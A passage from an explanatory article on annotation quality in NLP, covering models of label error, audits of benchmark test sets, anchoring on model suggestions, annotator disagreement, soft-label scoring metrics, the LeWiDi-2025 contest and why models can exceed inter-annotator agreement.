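Here $\mu_j$ is the true label and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the text. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is difficult for everyone, because grammatically "that can talk" could describe the cage. The term $\rho_i$ is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as making the same mistake about vitamins every time for lack of medical knowledge. The term $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing lapse, such as when a tired person mislabels a fact about Venus that they labelled correctly an hour earlier. Labels are categories and can't be added up, so in practice the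 sum determines the probability of a correct label.

In a second version of the model, each annotator has a personal true label, $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's settled reading of the text. This version allows for label variation, and a label is a mistake only if it differs from the annotator's own true label.

Mistakes from different sources need different remedies. Collecting more labels per text tends to average out lapses and individual habits, but it doesn't help with a text that misleads most readers. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates annotators' habits, has the same limitation because it has no term for difficult texts.

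Chew and colleagues compared labels with the consensus and found that errors depended most on the text. A typical label had about an 18% chance of counting as an error. The chance rose to about 32% for a text one standard deviation more difficult than average, and to about 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. Sentence length and shared vocabulary barely predicted errors. The odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs, but this finding is nearly circular. A pair counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and choosing the less popular of two accepted labels was an error by definition.

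The pattern reversed when a label counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. A typical label then had about a 7% chance of being an error, almost regardless of the text, but the chance was about 21% if the annotator was one standard deviation more error-prone. Chew and colleagues conclude that several individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one.

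That conclusion rests on four annotators, which is very few for measuring how much annotators differ. Also, a person who withdraws many labels may be a careful self-critic rather than a poor annotator. The study provides even less evidence about lapses, because nobody labelled the same text twice. Its two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same label.

### Audits of published test sets

Most test sets come without explanations, so auditors have to work from the labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. They had a classifier predict each example's label without training on that example, and flagged the examples where its prediction most strongly contradicted the given label. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, except in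 the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, including 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. These figures count both labels the checkers replaced and labels they rejected without agreeing on another. Of the 725 IMDB labels they rejected, they agreed on a different label for only 173, or 0.7% of the test set. No answer got a majority for the other 552. Many of those reviews may be mixed, in which case the original label was one defensible choice.

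Later audits of social media posts and reader comments report higher error rates, which also depend heavily on who judges the labels. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 German newspaper comments from a hate speech test set. Each disagreed with the original label on 16 to 26 comments, which would put the error rate at 18% to 29%, but all four agreed that the original was wrong on only five (5%). Each also marked 18 to 45 comments as lacking the context needed to decide. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports errors in 28 of 120 posts (23%) labelled for sentiment towards a topic, but it uses its own guidelines, so an annotator who had correctly followed a different rule would count as wrong.

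Auditors who check only flagged labels will also miss errors that follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit in which seven annotators worked for about two years on a test set of scanned documents. They found that 11.8% of the pages had a wrong label or one they were unsure about. Automatic detection of the kind Northcutt and colleagues used estimated the error rate at only 2% to 6% and found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. The classifier used for detection had learned the consistent mistakes from the labels and so predicted them confidently.

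Experts examined random ImageNet images that Northcutt and colleagues' method had not flagged, and found that about 16% of them also had a label problem. This raised the estimated share of ImageNet images with label problems from 6% to around 20%.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

An audit takes less work if language models pick out the suspicious labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for four datasets about whether one text is factually consistent with another. They combined the answers of four models and selected the cases where the combined answer contradicted the original label. Two of the researchers relabelled these cases without seeing the original label or the models' answer, then discussed their differences. In samples of 160 texts per dataset, they found error rates of 6%, 8%, 17% and 21%. In one error, the source text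 describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent".

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the datasets' original labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. It may have dropped because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes, although another model trained on the same labels kept its accuracy of 87%.

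This procedure favours the models used to choose which texts to recheck, because nobody rechecks a text on which the models and the original label agree. The size of this advantage again depends on whether the models and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the labels are right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, rechecking every disagreement raises the model's score from 86% to 95.5%, which is close to its true accuracy. If the annotators also made all of the model's mistakes, every disagreement is a label error and the corrected score is 100%.

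*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed the models' apparent errors and found that the annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. Counting these answers as correct would raise the models' accuracy to 87.5% and 91%, but the study calls that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the labels on which the models and annotators agreed. Rereading a random sample of those labels would help estimate how many errors the models and annotators share.

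### Models as auditors

Newer audits rely on models even more. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to questions from seven benchmarks, which mostly ask for the best of several chatbot answers or for the solution to a factual or mathematical problem. Their method comes from educational testing. For a model of ability $\theta$, the probability of giving the reference answer to a question is

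$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and $c$ and $d$ are the probabilities for very weak and very strong models. With a correct label, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged the question if 0 fitted better. In other words, a label is suspicious if stronger models reject it more often than weaker ones do.

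Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% were wrong. In one case, the answer labeled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Land and Bikel traced some of the errors to older datasets that the benchmarks had copied their questions from, so one bad label can distort several tests.

However, the 95% comes from GPT-5.4, which weighed the opinions of several strong models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when two models both answer a question wrongly, accurate models are more likely than less accurate ones to give the same wrong answer. When several strong models agree that a label is wrong, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. The risk of being misled is smaller for a geometry problem, where anyone can check the answer, than for a judgment of sentiment or hostility.

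The audit also found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, benefits from bad labels. The model rates chatbot answers and ranks high on one of the benchmarks. It agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the same faulty data or tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

Northcutt and colleagues found something similar among 34 image classifiers. On the ImageNet images whose labels the checkers corrected, the classifier that ranked first against the original labels ranked 29th against the corrected ones, and the classifier that had ranked last came first. This reversal is probably due in part to how the images were selected, because they were flagged for checking when a classifier closely related to the new top one gave them different labels. On the full test set, the corrections hardly changed the ranking.

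### Labels that people did not make alone

Shared errors are especially likely when a model has influenced the reference labels. Crowd workers can hand their task to a chatbot without telling anyone. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers produced by language models. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. In earlier studies cited in the paper, around a third of crowd workers used models for writing tasks.

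These figures are about writing. Workers have less reason to use a model when choosing a label, because it takes so little effort. But a copied label is harder to detect, since the researchers recognised model use mostly by its style and by unusually fast answers, and a single word has no style. If a third of the reference labels came from the model being tested, it would score about 91% when it should score 86%.

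Researchers recruited 165 crowd workers for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, disabled copying and pasting, and added bot checks. The workers still agreed with the study's other human annotators less than the language models did. This suggests most of the workers were not simply copying a good model's answers, though some may have been.

Researchers sometimes show annotators a model's suggestions to save time. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main texts were 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, either without help or with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and a label counted if at least three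 of them chose it.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's labels | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five annotators must agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so the whole rise in F1 came from the change in the reference labels. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Without them, annotators found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccination decision on data, and with them, 19. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, although they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

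The experiment doesn't establish which labels were better. The unaided crowd workers agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, so some suggestions may have corrected real mistakes. But even if they did, labels that moved towards GPT-4's answers can't provide an independent test of GPT-4. As Schroeder and colleagues point out, showing everyone the same suggestions also raises agreement among annotators, so a high alpha doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Experts might be harder to sway than crowd workers.

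Anchoring clearly produced errors in a task with verifiable answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Those who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

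*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found less reason to worry about showing annotators the model's labels. Two annotators checked a model's emotion and sentiment labels on 40 Polish texts, and they agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so Langner and colleagues showed the labels again for another 160 texts.

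A result from two annotators and 40 texts is weak evidence against a randomised experiment with 410 people. The annotators also had no written definitions and had seen the model's labels before they worked without them, so they may have learned from the model what counted as, for example, "inspiring". A fairer comparison would have assigned some annotators to work without the model's labels from the start.

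## Texts with more than one defensible label

Removing every mistake from a reference set would still leave some disagreement among its annotators, as it did with Weber-Genzel and colleagues' sentence pairs. Careful readers disagree for several reasons, and a researcher can often identify the reason by asking what would make them agree.

### Why careful readers disagree

"Great, another delay" sounds like a complaint from someone at an airport, but a student whose exam has just moved back a week could mean it sincerely. Annotators who see only this message have to guess, so their disagreement comes from missing context, which the previous message usually supplies. Messerschmidt et al. (2026), who studied why people and language models judge sentiment differently, also stress where, when and for whom someone makes a statement.

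"The food was superb and the service was appalling" is both positive and negative, so more context would not help annotators label it. Many codebooks allow only one label. One annotator chooses negative because they think bad service ruins a meal, and another chooses neutral as a compromise. They would agree if the researcher asked about the food and the service separately. The compromise also loses information, because on a five-point scale the review gets the same 3 as "The restaurant opens at six", which contains no opinion.

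Annotators can also understand a text the same way and still label it differently. Two people may agree that the writer of "The phone does what it should" is mildly satisfied, but if the codebook doesn't define the boundary between positive and neutral, one may label the review positive and the other neutral. Adding a sentence to the codebook that defines this boundary would resolve the disagreement.

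Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found this pattern in natural language inference, the task that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used. They sorted annotators' written explanations into eight types of reasoning. In one example, two annotators both rely on the fact that the first sentence doesn't mention something in the second, but one chooses "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

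They also compared four crowd workers who had labelled the same 115 sentence pairs. The workers' types of reasoning overlapped about as much when all four chose the same label (0.62, where 1 means identical) as when they split two against two (0.60). On the pairs from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.56, which suggests that differences in reasoning mattered more there. The types are broad, though, and two explanations of the same type can still rest on different readings.

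An investor may read "The company will cut 800 jobs, which saves it $90 million a year" as good news, and an employee may read it as bad news. They have the same context and accept the same facts, and neither needs to see the news as mixed, but they judge it from different standpoints. They would give the same label only if the codebook specified whose interests count. For Financial PhraseBank, Malo and colleagues told annotators to read as investors.

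Annotators' own views may affect their labels even when the instructions forbid it. *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (2025) describes a model that learned a political bias from its training labels, although the annotators had been told to judge the text and not their own feelings about it. The bias shrank significantly when the researchers removed training texts that mentioned political figures. They knew little about the annotators' politics beyond an incomplete voluntary survey, so the link to particular people's views is a plausible inference. A label that expresses the annotator's dislike of a politician is an error under those instructions, but it would be valid if the codebook had asked for readers' own reactions.

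*Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (2025) describes a related difference between annotators, some of whom focus on the words while others put themselves in somebody's place. An annotator who focuses on the words might label the sentence about layoffs neutral because it only reports figures, while one who imagines losing the job would not.

Researchers could save a lot of money if they could tell from the wording alone which texts will divide people. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 labels each. Words that complicate the logic of a sentence, such as "not", "most" and "only", explained just a few percent of the variation in disagreement. One of the most divisive pairs contains no such words. Its premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", and its hypothesis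 is that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of 100 people, 25 thought the hypothesis followed from the premise, 26 thought the premise contradicted it, and 49 chose neither.

ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which three out of five earlier annotators had agreed, so the result may not hold for easier pairs. But Choi also cites a 2026 study of a sentiment corpus in which the linguistic features of tweets had no meaningful association with annotator agreement. For now, the dependable way to find texts that divide annotators is to have several people label each one.

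### Agreement on sentiment and sarcasm

How much people disagree depends on the quality being rated and on the choice of texts. For *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (2025), Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues had 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, rate 100 sentences on five-point scales, with 25 sentences each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven language models available in August 2024, one of them with two prompts, rated the same sentences.

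| | Krippendorff's alpha, people | Krippendorff's alpha, models | Standard deviation of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.60 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.07 |

The 0.95 for sentiment is far higher than in most studies of real messages. Bojić and colleagues wrote or adapted the sentences to cover the whole scale, so the set includes clearly negative ones such as "I hate everything about this product". *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* reports a more typical figure. Five annotators judged whether 801 Canadian tweets were for, against or neutral towards public health measures during the pandemic, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.44.

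The alpha for sarcasm also needs careful interpretation, because alpha compares the disagreement about each text with the spread of all the ratings, and the sarcasm ratings were bunched towards the sarcastic end, with an average of 3.75. If we treat the five points as evenly spaced, alpha is roughly 1 minus the variance of the ratings within a sentence divided by their total variance. The variance within a sentence is then about 0.05 × 1.60² = 0.13 for sentiment and 0.75 × 1.07² = 0.86 for sarcasm, so a typical rating was about a third of a point from its sentence's average for sentiment and nine tenths of a point for sarcasm.

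People therefore disagreed much more about sarcasm. But if the sarcasm ratings had been as widely spread as the sentiment ratings, the same disagreement would have given an alpha of 1 − 0.86/2.56 = 0.66. By this rough calculation, more than half of the gap between 0.25 and 0.95 comes from the choice of sentences.

The sarcasm sentences also show two of the sources of ambiguity. "You've really outdone yourself this time" was meant to be overtly sarcastic, but it could be sincere praise, and the annotators were told to rely on the text alone. Bojić and colleagues classed "Oh great, another meeting. Just what I needed" as only moderately sarcastic. An annotator could easily rank the two the other way round, because nothing in the sentences marks the boundary between moderate and overt sarcasm.

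A researcher also has to decide whether sarcasm means what the writer intended or what readers perceive. Bojić and colleagues cite a dataset, iSarcasm, in which people labelled the sarcasm in their own tweets. Such labels show what the writer intended, but they can't show how strangers read the tweet.

The study concludes that language models can replicate human analysis of sentiment and political leaning. But its direct comparison with people used average ratings, and two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about individual sentences. The best newer models did very well on Haman's benchmark, which includes sarcasm, but that benchmark covers clear cases.

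### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

Many researchers in language processing now argue that a dataset should keep all its annotators' labels instead of merging them. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made the case in their 2015 article *Truth is a lie*, which lists seven "myths" of human annotation. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested the assumption that each inference item has one correct label. As Choi summarises their result, disagreement persists when more people label the items, and it is not just noise around a single true label. Barbara Plank's 2022 overview of this literature describes the consequences for data, modelling and evaluation.

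Persistent disagreement alone is weak evidence that a text has more than one defensible label. If annotators were careless enough to err 30% of the time, a thousand of them would still split about 70 to 30. But uniform carelessness can't explain why the split varies so much from text to text. In ChaosNLI, the crowd divided 80, 13 and 7 on one pair and 25, 49 and 26 on the one about tourist offices. Some of the divisive texts may still be difficult ones, with one right answer that many people miss. Ruling that out requires looking at the annotators' reasons.

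Disagreement is most informative when it is between groups. Suppose 100 people judge a joke about an ethnic minority. Of the 20 who belong to the minority, 15 find it hateful, and of the other 80, only 5 do. The majority label is "not hateful" by 80 to 20, and anyone who sees only that label can't tell that most of the minority members disagreed.

There are also good reasons to enforce one reading of a text. A platform that bans hate speech has to treat two identical posts alike, whoever reviews them. A political scientist who has defined protest to exclude riots doesn't need to know how many annotators would have preferred another definition. A dataset that keeps every label also keeps the careless ones, which look the same as minority views unless the annotators explained their reasons.

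Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that whether annotators should apply their own views depends on how the labels will be used. With a descriptive codebook, researchers invite those views, for example by asking "Do you find this post hateful?" This suits surveying and modelling different beliefs. To train a model that applies one belief consistently, researchers can use a prescriptive codebook, which means they discourage personal views and set a rule, such as that a post is hateful only if it attacks people for belonging to a protected group.

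Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators neither hold annotators to a shared rule nor set out to record their differing opinions. The creators acknowledge that annotators are subjective but don't manage this, so their datasets are partly subjective and have no clear use. For example, a codebook that defines hate speech in one vague sentence gives annotators hardly any rule to follow. The resulting labels don't measure public opinion either, because some annotators will have tried to guess what the researcher wanted.

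The meaning of an agreement coefficient depends on whether the codebook is prescriptive or descriptive. With a prescriptive codebook, an alpha of 0.40 suggests that the rules are unclear or that the annotators need more training. With a descriptive one, the same alpha may show that readers really do interpret the texts differently, and training the annotators to agree would hide this. A descriptive study also has to choose its annotators as carefully as its texts, because the labels describe a population of readers. Five students can apply a prescriptive rule about protected groups, but they can't represent the public in a descriptive study.

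A prescriptive rule can deal with most sources of ambiguity by drawing a boundary, specifying a standpoint or setting out how to label mixed reviews, but it can't supply missing context. If a researcher tells annotators to take "Great, another delay" literally unless the text itself shows that it is sarcastic, they will probably agree with each other more, but they will mislabel it whenever the writer was being sarcastic.

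### Comparing a model with a split verdict

A researcher who keeps the disagreement between annotators needs a way to score a model against it. The usual approach is to use a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each category. If 60 out of 100 annotators call a tweet positive and 40 call it negative, the soft label is 60% positive and 40% negative.

The model then also has to give a share for each label. A researcher can read the shares from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer words, count its answers over repeated runs, or have it predict each annotator's label and add up the predictions. These methods can give different shares, and the probability that a model answers "positive" is not necessarily an estimate of the share of readers who would.

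With categories that have no order, the simplest measure is the Manhattan distance. If $p_c$ is the share of annotators who chose category $c$ and $q_c$ is the model's share,

$$\text{Manhattan distance} = \sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. For the tweet that splits people 60 to 40:

| Model's answer (positive to negative) | Favours the majority label? | Manhattan distance |
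|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | yes | 0.8 |
| 60 to 40 | yes | 0 |
| 45 to 55 | no | 0.3 |

The models in the top two rows get the same accuracy score, although only one of them reflects the split in people's labels. The third model is scored as wrong, even though its shares are much closer to people's than a 100-to-0 answer is.

An ordered scale needs a measure that takes account of how far apart the points are. One item from a sarcasm dataset describes a man called Steve who says "hi!", and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the reply as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. A model that puts everything on 4 and a model that puts everything on 6 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, because nobody chose either point. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how much of the distribution has to move and how far. On a scale with steps of equal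 size,

$$W = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares at or below point $k$. For the model that answers 4, this gives 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.25. For the one that answers 6, it gives 4.25.

Researchers have also used cross-entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log q_c$, which is standard in training models but awkward as a score. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a model that matches the 60 to 40 split exactly gets 0.67, while a model that predicts 70 to 30 for a tweet that everyone calls positive gets 0.36, a better score for a poorer match. A model that predicts 100 to 0 for the split tweet gets an infinite penalty.

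### How many annotators a soft label needs

A soft label is an estimate of how readers in general would divide, and a poor one when there are few annotators. Suppose 60% of readers would label the tweet positive and 40% negative, and five of them, chosen at random, label it. In 32% of such samples, most of the five would choose negative. In another 8%, all five would choose positive, and the tweet would look unambiguous.

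The formula for planning the size of a reference set also gives the number of annotators needed to estimate how people divide over a single text. Estimating a 60 to 40 split to within ten percentage points takes about 92 annotators, and estimating it to within five points takes about 370. The 100 labels per item in ChaosNLI are therefore roughly the minimum for studying such splits.

Comparing models over many texts takes fewer annotators per text. Suppose readers in general split 60 to 40 on every text, and five annotators label each one. A model that always answers 60 to 40 would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the sampled labels, and a model that always answers 100 to 0 would average 0.80. This gap is smaller than it would be if the models were compared with the true split, but it is easy to see across a few hundred texts. The 0.33 would mislead someone who wants to know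 how good the better model is, because it comes entirely from having so few annotators. With 100 annotators per text, it would fall to about 0.08.

### The 2025 contest

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used these measures. It was the third Learning with Disagreements contest, in which programs have to predict how annotators split across labels. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which the organisers replaced with the Manhattan distance for unordered categories and the Wasserstein distance for scales.

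Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. In the sarcasm data, people rated replies in short imagined conversations. The irony data contained posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. In the paraphrase data, annotators judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The inference data came from Weber-Genzel and colleagues.

| Task | Items | Annotators per item | Best team's distance | Distance when always giving the commonest distribution |
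|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Irony (yes or no) | 18,778 | 5 on average | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase (−5 to 5) | 500 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| Inference (one or more of three labels) | 500 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The rows use different scales, so only the last two columns within a row are comparable. The teams did clearly better than the simple rule on paraphrase and inference, though each of those test sets held only 50 items. On irony, the improvement was small. But with only five annotators per text, even a perfect prediction would be at a distance of about 0.24 to 0.35 from the labels if readers in general divide between 60 to 40 and 90 to 10. Part of the best team's 0.42 may therefore come from having so few annotators per text.

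In a second part of the contest, the programs had to predict each individual annotator's answer. For irony, the winning team was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 32% for always giving the most common answer. No other team beat that rule by a statistically significant margin. It seems very hard to predict one person's sense of irony from about five labels per text, spread over 506 annotators.

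The overall winner, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets whose annotators often disagreed, and then on each contest dataset. Its prompts included as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. The runner-up used GPT-4o without further training and gave it ten of each annotator's earlier labels. All of the top three teams added up the predicted individual labels to get a soft label. The third-place team used a much smaller model built on BERT, but it tied for first on both paraphrase and inference and predicted individual annotators' labels better than any other team on those two tasks.

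The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped much more than the person's age, gender or nationality, which made almost no difference. Another team, which used RoBERTa, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. The contest therefore gives mixed evidence on whether people's standpoints differ along demographic lines.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), the runners-up, report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that their models often predicted that annotators would all agree on texts that look simple but divided them. In one item, someone recalls the old Indian coins that could buy a day's food, and another user replies "How old are you?" The reply could be a sincere question, but more than half of the annotators marked it as ironic.

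The models were good at imitating annotators' habits. One of the four paraphrase annotators gave most unrelated questions a 0, where the others preferred negative numbers, and the models learned to predict 0 for that annotator only. Predicting this habit raises a model's score in the contest, but the habit probably has little to do with the annotator's perspective. The annotators seem to have had different ideas of what 0 meant, which suggests that the line between 0 and the negative numbers was never clearly defined.

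All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't test whether a program can predict the views of new people. This limits its use for someone who wants a zero-shot model to label tweets without any labelled data, because the best methods need each annotator's earlier labels.

### What people leave out when they have to pick one

If each annotator has to choose a single category, a soft label can't distinguish disagreement among annotators from agreement that more than one label is reasonable, and adding annotators doesn't fix this. Suppose two tweets both have a soft label of 60% positive and 40% neutral. Everybody who read the first tweet thought that either label was reasonable, and 60% happened to pick positive. Of the second tweet's readers, 60% would accept only positive and 40% would accept only neutral. Either label would satisfy every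 reader of the first tweet, but at least 40% of the second tweet's readers would reject any label.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) build their argument on this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the conference version of their paper on models that grade other models. They call the usual instruction to select one rating "forced choice". The alternative is to ask each rater for a "response set", meaning all the ratings they consider reasonable. For the tweet that everyone found ambiguous, each response set would be {positive, neutral}. For the other tweet, 60% of the sets would contain only positive and 40% only neutral.

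The relation between the two kinds of answer is easy to write down. Let $\theta_S$ be the share of raters whose response set is $S$, and let $f_{c|S}$ be the probability that a rater with that set picks $c$ when only one answer is allowed. The share of forced-choice answers for $c$ is then

$$P(c) = \sum_{S \ni c} f_{c|S}\,\theta_S$$

Researchers who use forced choice want to know $\theta$, the raters' actual judgements, but they observe only $P(c)$, which also depends on $f$, the raters' habit of breaking ties. People and models can break ties differently. For example, a person and a model may both think that positive and neutral are reasonable labels, but the person may lean towards positive and the model towards neutral. Forced choice then records a disagreement even though their judgements are the same.

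Scoring models against only the most common human label can make a researcher choose the wrong model. Suppose a set contains 60 clear tweets and 40 that could reasonably be labeled positive or neutral, and that most people label those 40 positive. Model A labels all the clear tweets correctly and labels the ambiguous ones neutral. Model B mislabels 12 of the clear tweets and labels the ambiguous ones positive.

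| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority of forced choices | 60% | 88% |
| Labels that people consider reasonable | 100% | 88% |

Model B's forced-choice agreement is 28 points higher than model A's. But model A's apparent mistakes are all cases where it chose a different reasonable label from the human one, while model B's real mistakes are all on tweets with only one reasonable label.

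Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of validating a judge on 11 real rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. They looked at which system each method would select and how well that system performed. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. The study's tasks involve rating AI output, but the argument applies to any labelling task in which people have to choose one of several reasonable categories.

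Response sets take longer to collect because raters have to consider every category, and some raters will tick two boxes whenever they feel unsure. A rater who finds a tweet hard to understand may give the same set as one who understands it and sees two good readings. The scoring also has to penalise a model for including labels that people left out, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by marking every label as reasonable.

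### When a decision needs one answer

One objection to soft labels and response sets is that they only postpone a choice that a majority vote settles immediately. Somebody has to act on the labels. A moderator, for example, must either remove a post or leave it up, even when annotators are split.

It's true that the moderator needs a single decision, but it doesn't follow that the label behind it should be single. How many people must find a post hateful before a platform removes it depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Suppose a share $p$ of readers find the post hateful. If leaving it up does harm $L_{\text{keep}}$ to each of them, and removing it does harm $L_{\text{remove}}$ to each of the others, then removal does less harm overall when

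$$p > \frac{L_{\text{remove}}}{L_{\text{remove}} + L_{\text{keep}}}$$

If wrongly leaving a post up does three times as much harm as wrongly removing one, the platform should remove posts that more than a quarter of readers find hateful. It would remove a post that 40% of readers find hateful and keep one that 10% find hateful. A majority vote labels both posts "not hateful", so a platform that had stored only majority labels couldn't apply this rule or change the threshold later. A majority vote amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two harms are equal.

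The objection is stronger when a prescriptive codebook applies. If a platform's published rule counts only attacks on protected groups as hateful, the share of annotators who found a post hateful is irrelevant, and users can fairly expect one answer. The platform can still use splits among trained annotators to find posts that its rule doesn't clearly cover. It can then write the missing rule, read the surrounding conversation or send the post to a more senior reviewer.

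Researchers often only want to know how common a category is, so they don't need to settle on a label for each text. They can use the shares directly or report how much the result would change under different readings of the ambiguous texts. When they need one label per text, response sets show where the choice matters. If every rater accepts both positive and neutral, the researcher can set a tie-breaking rule in advance and apply it to both people and models. If some raters accept only positive and others only neutral, the researcher has to decide which group's reading the study is about.

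## Agreement among humans as the standard for a model

A model can match the reference labels more often than human annotators agree with each other. For example, two annotators might give the same label to only 68% of tweets while a model matches the reference labels on 74%. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that this is possible, contrary to what it describes as a common belief. Understanding why it is possible also helps show which comparisons between people and models are fair.

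### The ceiling argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Two annotators who apply the same codebook still differ on some texts, so nobody can fully predict a person's labels from the text.
2. A model has only the text and the codebook, so it can't predict the rest either.
3. A model therefore can't match an annotator more often than a second annotator does.
4. Reference labels come from annotators, so a model can't match them more often than annotators match each other.

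The first two steps are roughly right. A program that has seen a person's earlier labels can learn some of that person's habits, as the best entries in the 2025 contest did, but a zero-shot model has no earlier labels to learn from.

The third step fails because the second annotator is unpredictable too. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and errs independently. Two annotators give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that is always right matches an annotator whenever the annotator is right, 80% of the time. The first figure is lower because it reflects two people's mistakes instead of one person's.

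The third step can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two annotators would rank 100 reviews in the same order, from worst to best, but one calls a review positive from the 41st upwards and the other from the 61st. They disagree on 20 reviews. A model that calls reviews positive from the 51st upwards disagrees with each of them on only 10, so it matches each annotator 90% of the time, while they match each other 80% of the time. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, models could likewise agree with annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, especially when annotators were noisy and differed in how they classified the texts. Richie and colleagues add that real systems had already done so.

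The fourth step has a further problem, because a majority vote is more accurate than the people who cast the votes. With three annotators, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A model exactly as accurate as each of these annotators matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%. That is six points above the 68% agreement between annotators. A model that is right only 73% of the time would also reach 68%.

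| Comparison | Same label |
|---|---|
| One annotator and another | 68% |
| A model that is right 80% of the time and one annotator | 68% |
| The same model and the majority of three | 74% |
| An annotator and a majority that includes the annotator's own vote | 84% |
| A perfect model and one annotator | 80% |
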